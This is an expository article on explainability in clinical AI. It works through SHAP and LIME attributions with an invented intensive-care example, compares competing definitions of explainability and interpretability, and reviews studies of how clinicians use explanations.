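# Explainability as a wider concept than interpretability in clinical AI

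## How are the predictions of a clinical AI system explained?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In medicine, much of it concerns clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability of a health outcome from facts about a patient. Doctors given such an estimate usually want to know what it is based on, and researchers have built many tools that trace a prediction back to those facts. Researchers do not all agree that this is enough to make a system explainable.

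### Clinical prediction models

A clinical prediction model combines two or more facts about a patient, called predictors, into an estimate for that patient. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, lists well-known examples, including the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX tool for osteoporotic fractures. Doctors use the estimates to decide, for instance, whether to refer a patient for more tests or start a treatment. Machine learning has made new models quick to build. Collins and colleagues count at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models from the first twelve months of the pandemic.

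A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a later event, such as a death in hospital this week or a fracture within ten years. Prognosis requires data that track patients over time, and some patients are lost to follow-up before their outcomes are recorded. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) use "risk prediction" only for prognosis, though they acknowledge that the distinction is less clear for medical images.

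The most familiar input to a clinical AI system is a row of numbers and categories from the health record, such as age, earlier diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Other systems use images. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes models for X-rays, CT and MRI scans and digitised pathology slides, as well as models that combine images with records. Written notes can also be the input. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) used the notes that staff at one Boston hospital wrote when patients were admitted to intensive care. The notes covered the present illness, medical history, medication and physical examination, and the model used them to predict whether the patient would die during the stay.

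### Readable models and added explanations

One way to explain a model is to build it so that people can read it. Examples include a short decision tree and a points score, which assigns points for factors such as age and a fast pulse and uses a table to convert the total into a risk. These inherently interpretable models need no separate explanation, but whether a model qualifies depends on its size as well as its type. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, point out that a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

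Most image models, and many models that use patient records, are too large for a person to read and understand, so developers add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients, for example by ranking the predictors by importance. A local explanation covers one prediction for one patient, which is what a doctor treating the patient usually wants. The two can differ, since a predictor that has little effect on average may decide a particular case.

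The most common local explanations are feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the prediction. SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) calculates these shares using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players, with the patient's features as the players. According to the review *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, SHAP is by far the most widely adopted attribution method in the medical literature.

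LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the patient's data and running the model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real patient more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a patient whom a model has classed as having flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

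For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the scan to mark the regions that most influenced the output. Some methods calculate how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses an inner layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Either way, the radiologist can see which region was influential but has to guess which property of it mattered.

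Example-based explanations use cases to explain a prediction. Hou and Wang retrieved the three most similar patients from the training data whose outcome matched the prediction, and showed their notes beside the new patient's. A counterfactual explanation describes a hypothetical change to the patient's data that would have led to a different output. Markus and colleagues quote a diabetes example that states what a patient's risk score would be if their serum insulin level were 154.3.

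### A worked prediction

SHAP attributions add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the prediction f(x) for a patient x with M features as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the baseline, the prediction one would make without knowing any of the patient's features, and each other φ is the contribution of one feature. The prediction is the baseline plus the sum of these contributions.

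In an invented example, a model predicts the risk that a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The baseline risk is 0.10. A high blood lactate, often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, adds 0.12. Age adds 0.05, and a normal blood pressure subtracts 0.03.

0.10 + 0.12 + 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.24

The contributions are calculated by entering the patient's values one at a time and recording how much each changes the prediction, which can depend on the order. If lactate goes in first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and age then raises it to 0.27. If age goes in first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.13, and lactate then raises it to 0.27. Lactate therefore adds 0.10 in one order and 0.14 in the other, because in this model a high lactate raises the risk more in an older patient. SHAP averages the two, giving lactate 0.12 and age 0.05. (For simplicity, this example assumes that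 blood pressure lowers the risk by 0.03 in any position.) Lundberg and Lee prove that this averaging is the only additive scheme with three properties: the shares sum exactly to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets, so software usually approximates the contributions.

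A doctor learns from the finished sum that lactate is the main reason this patient's risk is above the baseline, and she can check that reason against what she knows. If a nurse drew the blood just after a seizure, which temporarily raises lactate, the doctor has reason to distrust the 0.24. Developers can use the same information to catch gross errors. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, a flaw that is hard to spot in raw data but obvious once the number appears in a list of reasons.

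A SHAP contribution of 0.12 from lactate is not evidence that lowering lactate would reduce the risk of death, because the model has learned associations, and lactate may only accompany whatever is killing the patient. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, their primer for clinical researchers, that SHAP charts can also use log-odds, a scale on which contributions still add up but no longer represent percentage points of risk.

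### Fidelity

An explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the model. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Markus and colleagues divide it into soundness, meaning the explanation is true of the model, and completeness, meaning it contains enough information to compute the output for a given input. An inherently interpretable model has both because it is its own explanation.

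Feature attributions are incomplete by design. A doctor who distrusts the invented patient's lactate result might subtract its attribution of 0.12 and arrive at a risk of 0.12. But without lactate, this model would have returned 0.10, which is the baseline plus 0.03 for age alone and minus 0.03 for blood pressure. The attributions don't show the interaction between age and lactate because they average over it. LIME has a further limit, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. Its simple sum aims to match the model only near the patient, and if the model is highly nonlinear even there, no faithful simple sum may exist.

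Soundness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation of a large model's prediction to compare with. Researchers use indirect checks instead, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's performance drops. For some explanations, there is little reason to expect fidelity. In one of their four methods, Hou and Wang gave a large language model the admission note and the predicted outcome, and asked it for the three best reasons for and against. A different model had made the prediction, so the reasons can be medically sensible but unconnected to the computation that produced it.

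### Why two methods can disagree

Padmanabhan and colleagues use two methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain the same prediction from one model. The model estimates the probability of heart disease from eleven features, and it gives "patient 22" a fairly low score. Under SHAP, the type of chest pain has the largest influence and lowers the score (−0.15), while the slope of one segment of the heart trace (the ST slope) raises it (+0.14). Under LIME, the ST slope contributes +0.19 and the type of chest pain only −0.02, and the main reason for the low score is the absence of chest pain during exercise (−0.13).

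The two charts may both be correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such differences to choices built into every method that few users see. One is the reference group with which the patient is compared. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.24, the contributions sum to 0.14 against a baseline of 0.10, which looks alarming, but to −0.06 in a unit where the average risk is 0.30, which looks reassuring. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for diagnosis of drug-resistant tuberculosis* provides a real example. Its baseline is 0.931, so the charts for two high-risk patients, at 0.937 and 0.930, have only tiny bars and show almost nothing about why the risk is high.

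The software must also choose what to substitute for a feature it leaves out. It can draw values at random from other patients, which may produce a combination that no real patient could have. Or it can draw only values that fit the rest of this patient's data, but then measurements that are merely correlated with the important one also get credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats these as two versions of SHAP, the first for learning how the model works and the second for learning about the disease. They give the same results only when the features are independent, which clinical measurements seldom are. For example, creatinine and the kidney filtration rate (eGFR) carry nearly the same information, and the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can split the credit between such pairs arbitrarily.

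LIME requires additional choices, mainly how to alter the copies and how close a copy must be to the original to count. It also samples at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping numerical inputs into bins. In most settings, the grouping changed LIME's output no more than rerunning LIME did.

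It is less clear how often these differences matter in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of a single prediction. They also compared six explanation methods and found that agreement depended heavily on which two were compared and on the data. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image regions very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that rank individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. None of the data were medical, and later medical studies have had mixed results. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME gave the same top three features (ejection fraction, diabetes and age). In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency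 in multi-source diabetes prediction*, no two of the three methods compared had a rank correlation above 0.11. One of those methods measures loss of accuracy across all patients rather than each feature's share of a single prediction, but the other two, SHAP and LIME, agreed no better with each other.

Explanation methods may tend to agree when a few features dominate a prediction and disagree when many features each contribute a little. Text is the extreme case because every word is a feature. For one medical abstract that a model had classified correctly, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) found no word that all five of its explanation methods had selected.

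### What the sum leaves out

Even if none of these problems arises and every method agrees on +0.12 for lactate, +0.05 for age and −0.03 for blood pressure, the doctor still does not know which patients the model was trained on. The training data can change the explanation. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 for one lung cancer patient when the model was trained on a sample balanced between people with and without the disease, but 0.01 when it was trained on the original records. Each chart described its own model, so a reader who saw only one could not tell that the other model gave age a different weight.

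She also may not know exactly which outcome the 0.24 probability refers to. If the outcome is death in hospital, a patient who goes home and dies the next day counts as a survivor.

The sum also doesn't show how well the model works for patients like this one. If the model is well calibrated, about 24 of every 100 patients with this score will die, but the four numbers add up to 0.24 whether or not it is. Hou and Wang's intensive care model, for example, scored 87.9% on a measure that amounts to plain accuracy for a two-way choice. Predicting survival for everyone would have scored 89.6%, because 8,797 of the 9,822 patients in the test data survived. The model did find some of the deaths, which predicting survival for everyone cannot do, but a clinician could not learn any of this from highlighted words in an admission note.

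Mesinovic and colleagues include data handling, problem definition, and bias in explainability. On narrower definitions, a doctor ought to know these things about a system, but its explanation is complete without them. The doctor in the example has a correct account of how three measurements produced a risk of 0.24. If she cannot tell whose data the model was trained on, what it predicts, or how far to rely on it for this patient, does she have an explanation of the prediction or only of the calculation?

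## In what sense is explainability wider than interpretability?

Mesinovic and colleagues would say that the doctor has an explanation only of the calculation. She can interpret the 0.24 because she can trace it to lactate, age and blood pressure, but in their view this does not make the system explainable. Other researchers distinguish the two terms differently, some do not distinguish them, and a few treat interpretability as the wider term.

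### The wide definition

In their section on definitions, Mesinovic and colleagues call explainability "a wider concept which includes interpretability". They say it also includes the user's experience of the system, the integration of data, the motivation and definition of the problem, and bias and fairness.

They define interpretability as how well people can understand a model's outputs in terms of its inputs. Their example is a model that predicts heart attacks from measurements taken over time and can highlight the heart rate trends that mattered to the prediction. Explainability is wider because it can also cover how the model learned and how the system relates to the people around it, including what a result means, how it affects patients and whether those who rely on it can follow it.

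For the invented intensive care patient, interpretation gives the doctor the 0.12 for lactate. A deeper explanation might cover the interaction between lactate and age. A wider one would cover whose records the developers used, whether a death the day after discharge counts as a death, and whether the estimate is as reliable for women as for men.

The definition is unusual because everything it adds to interpretability lies outside the model. Many researchers want explanations to go deeper into the model instead. For instance, *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) describes interpretability as looking at the model and explainability as looking inside it, and its definition includes nothing outside the model.

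Mesinovic and colleagues do not use the wide definition throughout. In their introduction, they define explainability as a system's readiness to give people robust explanations of its decisions or the logic behind them, without mentioning data, problems or fairness. Their abstract suggests a way to reconcile the two definitions, by treating the narrow sense as the usual one in AI and adding fairness, bias, trust and transparency as further aspects in clinical risk prediction. On this reading, the wide definition is a claim about medicine, but their argument for it is about explanation in general.

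### Explanation as a social act

The argument for treating explainability as wider is that a person can interpret alone, whereas explaining takes place between people. The social part of this argument draws on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* by the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018), which surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation. Miller concluded that explaining is a transfer of knowledge within a conversation or other interaction, in which people adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes. A display of causes is therefore not necessarily an explanation. Miller argues that much work in explainable AI gets no further than such displays, and that for most models it is unreasonable to expect lay users to make sense of the displays.

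In an invented dialogue in Miller's article, a user asks a system why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the system answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the system replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. The conversation has moved from the picture to the training data and then to the choice of problem, both of which are on Mesinovic and colleagues' list. A doctor who asks why lactate counts for so much, and then whether the training data included anyone who had just had a seizure, is likewise moving from a prediction to the data behind it.

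Other findings in the same article fit the wide definition less well. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so a good answer depends on which alternative they have in mind. The doctor may be asking why this patient's risk is higher than it was yesterday, and telling her where the data came from would not answer her. Miller gives a good reason to have information about data and purpose ready for people who ask, but a much weaker reason to require it in every explanation.

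Miller also writes, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'." In Miller's usage, both words mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and an explanation is one way to gain that understanding. So Mesinovic and colleagues can cite Miller for the view that explaining is social, but not for the view that explainability is wider than interpretability.

### Where the survey is unsettled

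To judge published models, Mesinovic and colleagues turn the concept into guiding questions under five headings. Slightly shortened, they are:

- Interpretability: do the researchers comment on the most important features, which methods did they use, and how far did they validate them clinically?
- Fairness: have they evaluated, diagnosed, visualised, communicated or addressed bias?
- Bias: do they discuss possible sources of bias, including the data, and the risk of bias in later use?
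- Transparency: did they consult clinicians, other experts or patients, and do they report those people's needs, motivations and limitations?
- Trust: did they check the results and the explanations against noise, and do they give confidence intervals or standard errors?

These headings do not match the definition. Trust and transparency have headings but are missing from the definition's list. Data integration is on that list but has no heading, and the data come up only as a possible source of bias. The definition of the problem comes up only through the "motivations" under transparency. Someone could work through all five headings and rate a model highly without asking how its developers merged records from two hospitals.

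Transparency complicates this distinction the most. Mesinovic and colleagues define a transparent system as one whose makers have made its motivation, design and implementation clear to the people concerned, and describe transparency as "focused on the user experience with the system as a whole". But motivation and user experience are also supposed to help make explainability wider than interpretability. If transparency is part of explainability, as the abstract implies, they have counted both items twice. If it is a separate quality, both may belong to transparency instead of explainability.

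One fix would be to use "transparency" for disclosure and "explainability" for whether people understand what has been disclosed. A hospital that posts a model's technical file on its website has been transparent, but a doctor who cannot follow the file still lacks an explanation. This distinction fits most of what they write, though they do not put it this way.

Trust is also awkward because they tie it to good predictions and good calibration, and they call it the hardest of these concepts to separate from the rest. If trust is part of explainability, then an inaccurate model is to that extent less explainable, however well everyone understands its errors, which few other researchers would accept.

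### Narrower and stricter definitions

Markus and colleagues also define explainability more widely than interpretability, but they add only fidelity. They call a system explainable if people can interpret the model itself, or if the model comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. An interpretable explanation has clarity, meaning that it gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar patients, and parsimony, meaning that it is compact. Their definition covers the model and its explanation, but not the data or the choice of problem.

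They write that understanding how the data were collected is "at least as important as explainability", and they recommend reports on data quality, external validation and regulation as complementary measures. They add that researchers can test a model's fairness or robustness directly, without using an explanation. A doctor who followed their advice would end up with much the same information as one who followed Mesinovic and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about how much of it to call explainability.

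Markus and colleagues' definition of explainability covers little but can still be hard to meet. Taken literally, it excludes a system whose only explanation is a SHAP chart, because feature attributions are incomplete. In practice they are more lenient, and allow developers to give up some fidelity where explainability is only somewhat important.

*A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Combi, Amico and colleagues, 2022) describes explainability as something that emerges where four properties overlap, not merely as a characteristic of the model. The system must be interpretable, so that users can sense the cause of a decision and predict what the system will do, and understandable, so that they can find out how it works. It must also be usable, meaning easy to learn and operate, and useful, meaning that it meets a need.

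Combi and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts which surgical patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They count it as understandable because it predicts well, generalises to other hospitals, and its mathematics is known. But it may be useless for reducing readmissions if it relies on gender and postcode, which nobody can change. The example is less decisive than it looks, because a hospital could still use the network to choose which patients to telephone after discharge, even though those features are fixed. Combi and colleagues accept that usefulness depends on the user and the task, so the same network, with the same explanations, can be explainable in one ward but not in another.

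Combi and colleagues also discuss data and problem definition, but as groundwork. They say that before building anything, developers should work out who makes the decision and when, how staff collect the data, and why some data are missing. They expect this to lead to explainable systems, but do not list it among the four characteristics.

### Enough for the doctor and the patient

Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, come closest to the wide definition, though they start by asking how little explanation would be enough. They focus on how doctors and patients can understand what the model implies for care, rather than on how the model works. Their answer includes the origin and use of the data, the risk of bias, performance and uncertainty. An explanation of the algorithm may help, but they consider it neither completely necessary nor sufficient.

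One example is an algorithm that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles very well as long as the photographs are good. A doctor who knows this can disregard the output when a picture is blurred, and knowing the mathematics would not change her decision. Another example is an application that judges from images alone whether an ovarian cyst looks malignant. Doctors need to know that the application ignores age, menopausal status and family history so they can judge whether the result applies to their patient. Feature attribution would not reveal this, because it covers only the inputs that a model has.

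They also argue that medicine already accepts partial explanations. For many years, anaesthetists put patients to sleep without knowing exactly how the drugs caused unconsciousness, but they knew the risks and benefits. The amount of explanation needed depends on the stakes, so a tool that diagnoses nail fungus needs less than one that diagnoses heart attacks. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues want high explainability for risk prediction in particular.

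This is a better argument for including the data than the argument from conversation, because it starts from decisions that the information would change. It also supports leaving out information that wouldn't change any decision. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues note that nobody had studied how much explanation it takes to overload a doctor or a patient, and explanations are more likely to reach that point under a definition that keeps adding topics.

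### What philosophers mean by explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think that research on explainable AI has reinvented the wheel. Philosophers of science have worked on explanation for decades, and four of their accounts apply to neural networks without any change:

- On the deductive-nomological account, people explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts.
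- On the inductive-statistical account, they show that statistical laws and facts make it probable.
- On the causal-mechanical account, they trace the processes and interactions that led to it.
- On the new mechanist account, they describe the parts and activities that regularly produce it.

Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. To explain one result deductively, someone would list the values of the pixels, the weights and connections in the network, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable class. The result follows from these. For a larger network the list is longer, but it explains the result just as well, so they conclude that all such networks are already explainable. Complexity reduces understanding, which depends on the person. Interpretation turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand,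 as LIME does when it replaces a network with a short sum.

Some philosophers object that an explanation fails if it helps nobody understand. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not yet understand, and that doing so is a normal part of learning. They may be right about the word "explanation", but a complete list of a model's weights would not help a doctor understand the model any better, and she wants what Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation.

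The mammogram case helps locate the disagreement. Erasmus and colleagues cite weights and pixels to explain a single classification, but to explain why the network is usually right, they cite how it was trained and the mammograms in the training set. The training data help answer only the second question. Much of what Mesinovic and colleagues add can likewise be seen as answering further questions about the system, rather than giving better answers to the first.

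### Has usage converged?

Researchers define the basic terms differently. Combi and colleagues call a neural network understandable because its mathematics is known, while Erasmus and colleagues call it explainable for much the same reason but say this does not make it understandable. According to Habiba and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretable" only for inherently interpretable models and "explainable" for models with post hoc explanations. In this usage, neither term is wider than the other, because they name two ways of building a system.

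Researchers also read the same paper differently. Markus and colleagues follow *Explaining Explanations*, a 2018 article by Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, in making interpretability one part of explainability. Habiba and colleagues cite the same article for the view that interpretability is the broader concept.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats most of the disputed items as separate. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from NIST's framework for managing AI risks, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, "accountable and transparent" as another, and fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a third. NIST tells developers to balance these characteristics against one another, which would make little sense if fairness were part of explainability. The framework is under revision.

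Usage has shifted somewhat in reviews from 2026, but not towards the wide definition. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" for models that are transparent by design and "explainability" for post hoc methods. It follows a system from data collection to monitoring after deployment, but under the heading of trust rather than explainability. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no clear consensus on the two terms and that many authors use them interchangeably. It adopts a similar distinction, in which explainability means producing additional information about a model's reasons.

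Padmanabhan and colleagues draw yet another distinction, in which interpretability concerns a model's overall logic and explainability concerns the reasons for an individual prediction. This makes explainability the narrower concept. They place the training data, the population covered and the model's performance under transparency. All three reviews discuss the topics that the wide definition adds, but none counts them as part of explainability. Three reviews are a small sample, but anyone who uses "explainability" in the wide sense in 2026 is likely to be misunderstood.

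### Three meanings of "wider"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "wider". It can mean that more has to be explained, such as the data and the choice of outcome as well as the prediction. It can mean that a system must meet more conditions, so fewer systems qualify. Or it can mean that an explanation must satisfy more people, such as patients and nurses as well as engineers.

A system can come with good information about its training data but poor explanations of its individual outputs, or the reverse. A hospital might publish forty pages on a model's training data and still be unable to explain why a patient scored 0.24. A points score printed on a card meets both conditions set by Markus and colleagues, and any nurse can use it, but the card does not show which patients the score was developed on.

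The second meaning also resolves an apparent contradiction. Mesinovic and colleagues take part of their account of interpretability from a 2020 review by Pantelis Linardatos and colleagues. According to Ebraheem and colleagues, that review concluded that interpretability is the broader term because a model can be interpretable without being explainable. Mesinovic and colleagues agree that such models are possible, but they call explainability the wider concept. Each side can call its own term wider because explainability has more requirements and therefore applies to fewer systems.

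| Source | What makes a system explainable | Which meaning of "wider" it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mesinovic and colleagues | Interpretability together with user experience, data integration, problem definition, and bias and fairness | More topics and more people; unclear on conditions |
| Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues | Enough information for doctors and patients to grasp what the model implies for care | More topics and more people |
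| Combi and colleagues | Interpretability, understandability, usability and usefulness, all at once | More conditions and more people |
| Markus and colleagues | An interpretable model, or an explanation that is interpretable and faithful | More conditions |
| Habiba and colleagues | People can understand the model's inner workings | More topics, all of them inside the model |
| Erasmus and colleagues | A scientific explanation of the output exists, whether or not anyone understands it | None |
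| Miller | The same as interpretability | None |
| Rudin, Borra and colleagues | Post hoc explanations accompany the model | None |
| Ebraheem and colleagues | Additional information clarifies the model's reasons | None |
| Padmanabhan and colleagues | There is a rationale for the individual prediction | None; explainability is the narrower term |
| NIST | Paired with interpretability, and listed apart from transparency and fairness | None |

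Whether the wide definition adds conditions as well as topics matters in practice. Suppose a model predicts worse for one group of patients, and its developers measure the gap and tell every doctor about it. They have explained the bias if it is only a topic to cover, but if fairness is a condition, the system is not explainable until they have dealt with the gap. Mesinovic and colleagues support both readings. Their guiding question on fairness is satisfied if researchers have communicated or addressed the bias, but elsewhere they write that stating a bias is not enough and that further steps must follow.

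Bias seems better treated as a topic to explain than as a condition of explainability. If fairness were a condition, an update that made the model less fair would also make it less explainable, even if the doctor understood it as well as before. Data integration and problem definition also work as topics, since a developer can explain either to a doctor. User experience does not, because nobody needs to explain to the doctor what using the system is like for her. It belongs on the list only because an explanation has to work for the person who receives it, and researchers have to test the explanation with that person to find out whether it does.

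## What does the user's experience add?

The argument for including user experience in explainability is that an explanation succeeds only if a particular person understands it and can act on it. A SHAP chart that a data scientist reads easily may mean nothing to a nurse. On this view, the chart explains the prediction only to the data scientist, however faithful it is to the model. Several researchers have based definitions on this idea, and by 2026 enough doctors had taken part in experiments to test it.

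### Explanation as a relationship

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, argue that transparency is a relationship between an algorithm and its user, not a property of the algorithm. They call it an affordance, a word designers use for what an object allows a given person to do. A flight of stairs affords climbing to most adults but not to someone in a wheelchair. Similarly, a heat map may make an image model transparent to a radiologist but not to the patient, and engineers cannot settle the matter by inspecting the model. (By transparency they mean what others call interpretability or explainability.)

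Chen and colleagues reviewed 68 studies of medical imaging from 2012 to 2021 and found that few developers had considered the users. Only 30 of the studies specified their users, who were always care providers, never patients. None began with research into what the users needed, and only three tested the result with them. They ask developers to grade their evidence about users, from level 0 for no evidence to level 3 for repeated rounds of user feedback during development.

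In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) reserve "explainability" for the technical job of highlighting the parts of the data or model that contributed to a prediction. They coin a second term, "causability", for how far an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". They model the term on usability, which designers measure by watching people use a product.

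Holzinger and colleagues call explainability a property of a system and causability a property of a person. But their definition implies that causability also depends on the explanation, since the same doctor might gain causal understanding from one chart and none from another. A bigger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that most machine learning models are not causal, so there may be no causal account for the user to grasp. A doctor who concludes from a SHAP chart that lactate is killing the invented intensive care patient may feel that she understands the case very well, so a useful measure of causability would have to check whether her conclusion is true.

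Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that an explanation should cover the people using an AI system as well as the model, because black boxes do no work by themselves. One way to do this is "social transparency", which adds notes to the AI's output recording who did what with it, when and why. In their example, a software seller called Aziz follows an AI tool's suggested price. The tool lists its main reasons for the price, but the client finds it too high and walks out. Aziz might have bid differently if he had known that more than 65% of his peers had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

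In a clinical version, the doctor might see a colleague's note beside the 0.24, written an hour ago, saying that she had ignored the score because a nurse drew the blood just after a seizure. No feature attribution could supply that information. Ehsan and Riedl report that, in a study of AI users in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, such notes helped people judge how far to trust the system. The notes also work when nobody can inspect the model. But they could spread mistakes. If most of a ward has wrongly dismissed an alert, their notes give the next doctor another reason to dismiss it.

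### What clinicians ask for

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. None of them used AI-driven decision support at work, and three still charted observations on paper. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger an early warning score. For each of two patients, the screen showed the top three factors behind the prediction according to two explanation methods. In one case, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that set off the alarm, while the second method missed it. In the other case, both methods found the right sign but ranked it differently.

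The clinicians did not mind the disagreement much, provided the alert was right. Six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, since it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong with the patient. A senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion.

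This is only partly reassuring about conflicting explanations. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the prediction was correct, so ignoring a bad explanation did no harm. Twelve of the fourteen also linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and a doctor is least likely to question an explanation that matches her first guess. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most at the start and less as staff get used to a tool. That is plausible, but it rests on the expectations of people who did not have such a tool.

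Ten of the clinicians wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, rather than routine facts such as length of stay. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was and where it might be biased.

In *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), 11 clinicians in the Netherlands expressed similar wishes. Shown three types of explanation, most preferred feature importance scores to counterfactuals or rules because they could take in the scores at a glance. The same simplicity made some of them suspicious, and one found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. About half asked, unprompted, about the model's training data and validation. One clinician said that a doctor may trust a device and still feel uneasy about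 answering for a decision that did not come from her own thinking.

Both groups wanted to know about more than the single output, which gives some support to the wide definition. But the samples are small, and people interested in AI are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Clinicians may also act differently from what they say. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that earlier research by Gaube and colleagues found that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it.

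### Doctors deciding with and without explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large early trial in JAMA in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes its design. The team gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, a model rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The team randomly assigned half of the clinicians to also see a heat map of the chest X-ray.

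Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The team also tested models deliberately trained to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on their own. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the drop with heat maps as 9.1 points, so the explanations recovered about a fifth of the loss.

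The heat maps correctly pointed to irrelevant features that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and a clinician who understood this had good reason to ignore the models' advice. The trial is strong evidence that an explanation can be faithful and still fail its users, as one would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument. It is weaker evidence about why the heat maps failed, because the clinicians may have misread them, barely looked at them, or seen the problem and deferred to the model anyway.

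Later trials have mostly found that explanations add little to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 23 of them from 2025. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map added to the prediction. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of it were for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

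Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people diagnosing skin conditions. According to Digital Health Insights, the physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7% when a language model explained it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some studies do report a benefit, such as the 2025 eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. Reviews find mixed results. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the thirteen that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found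 that performance got worse.

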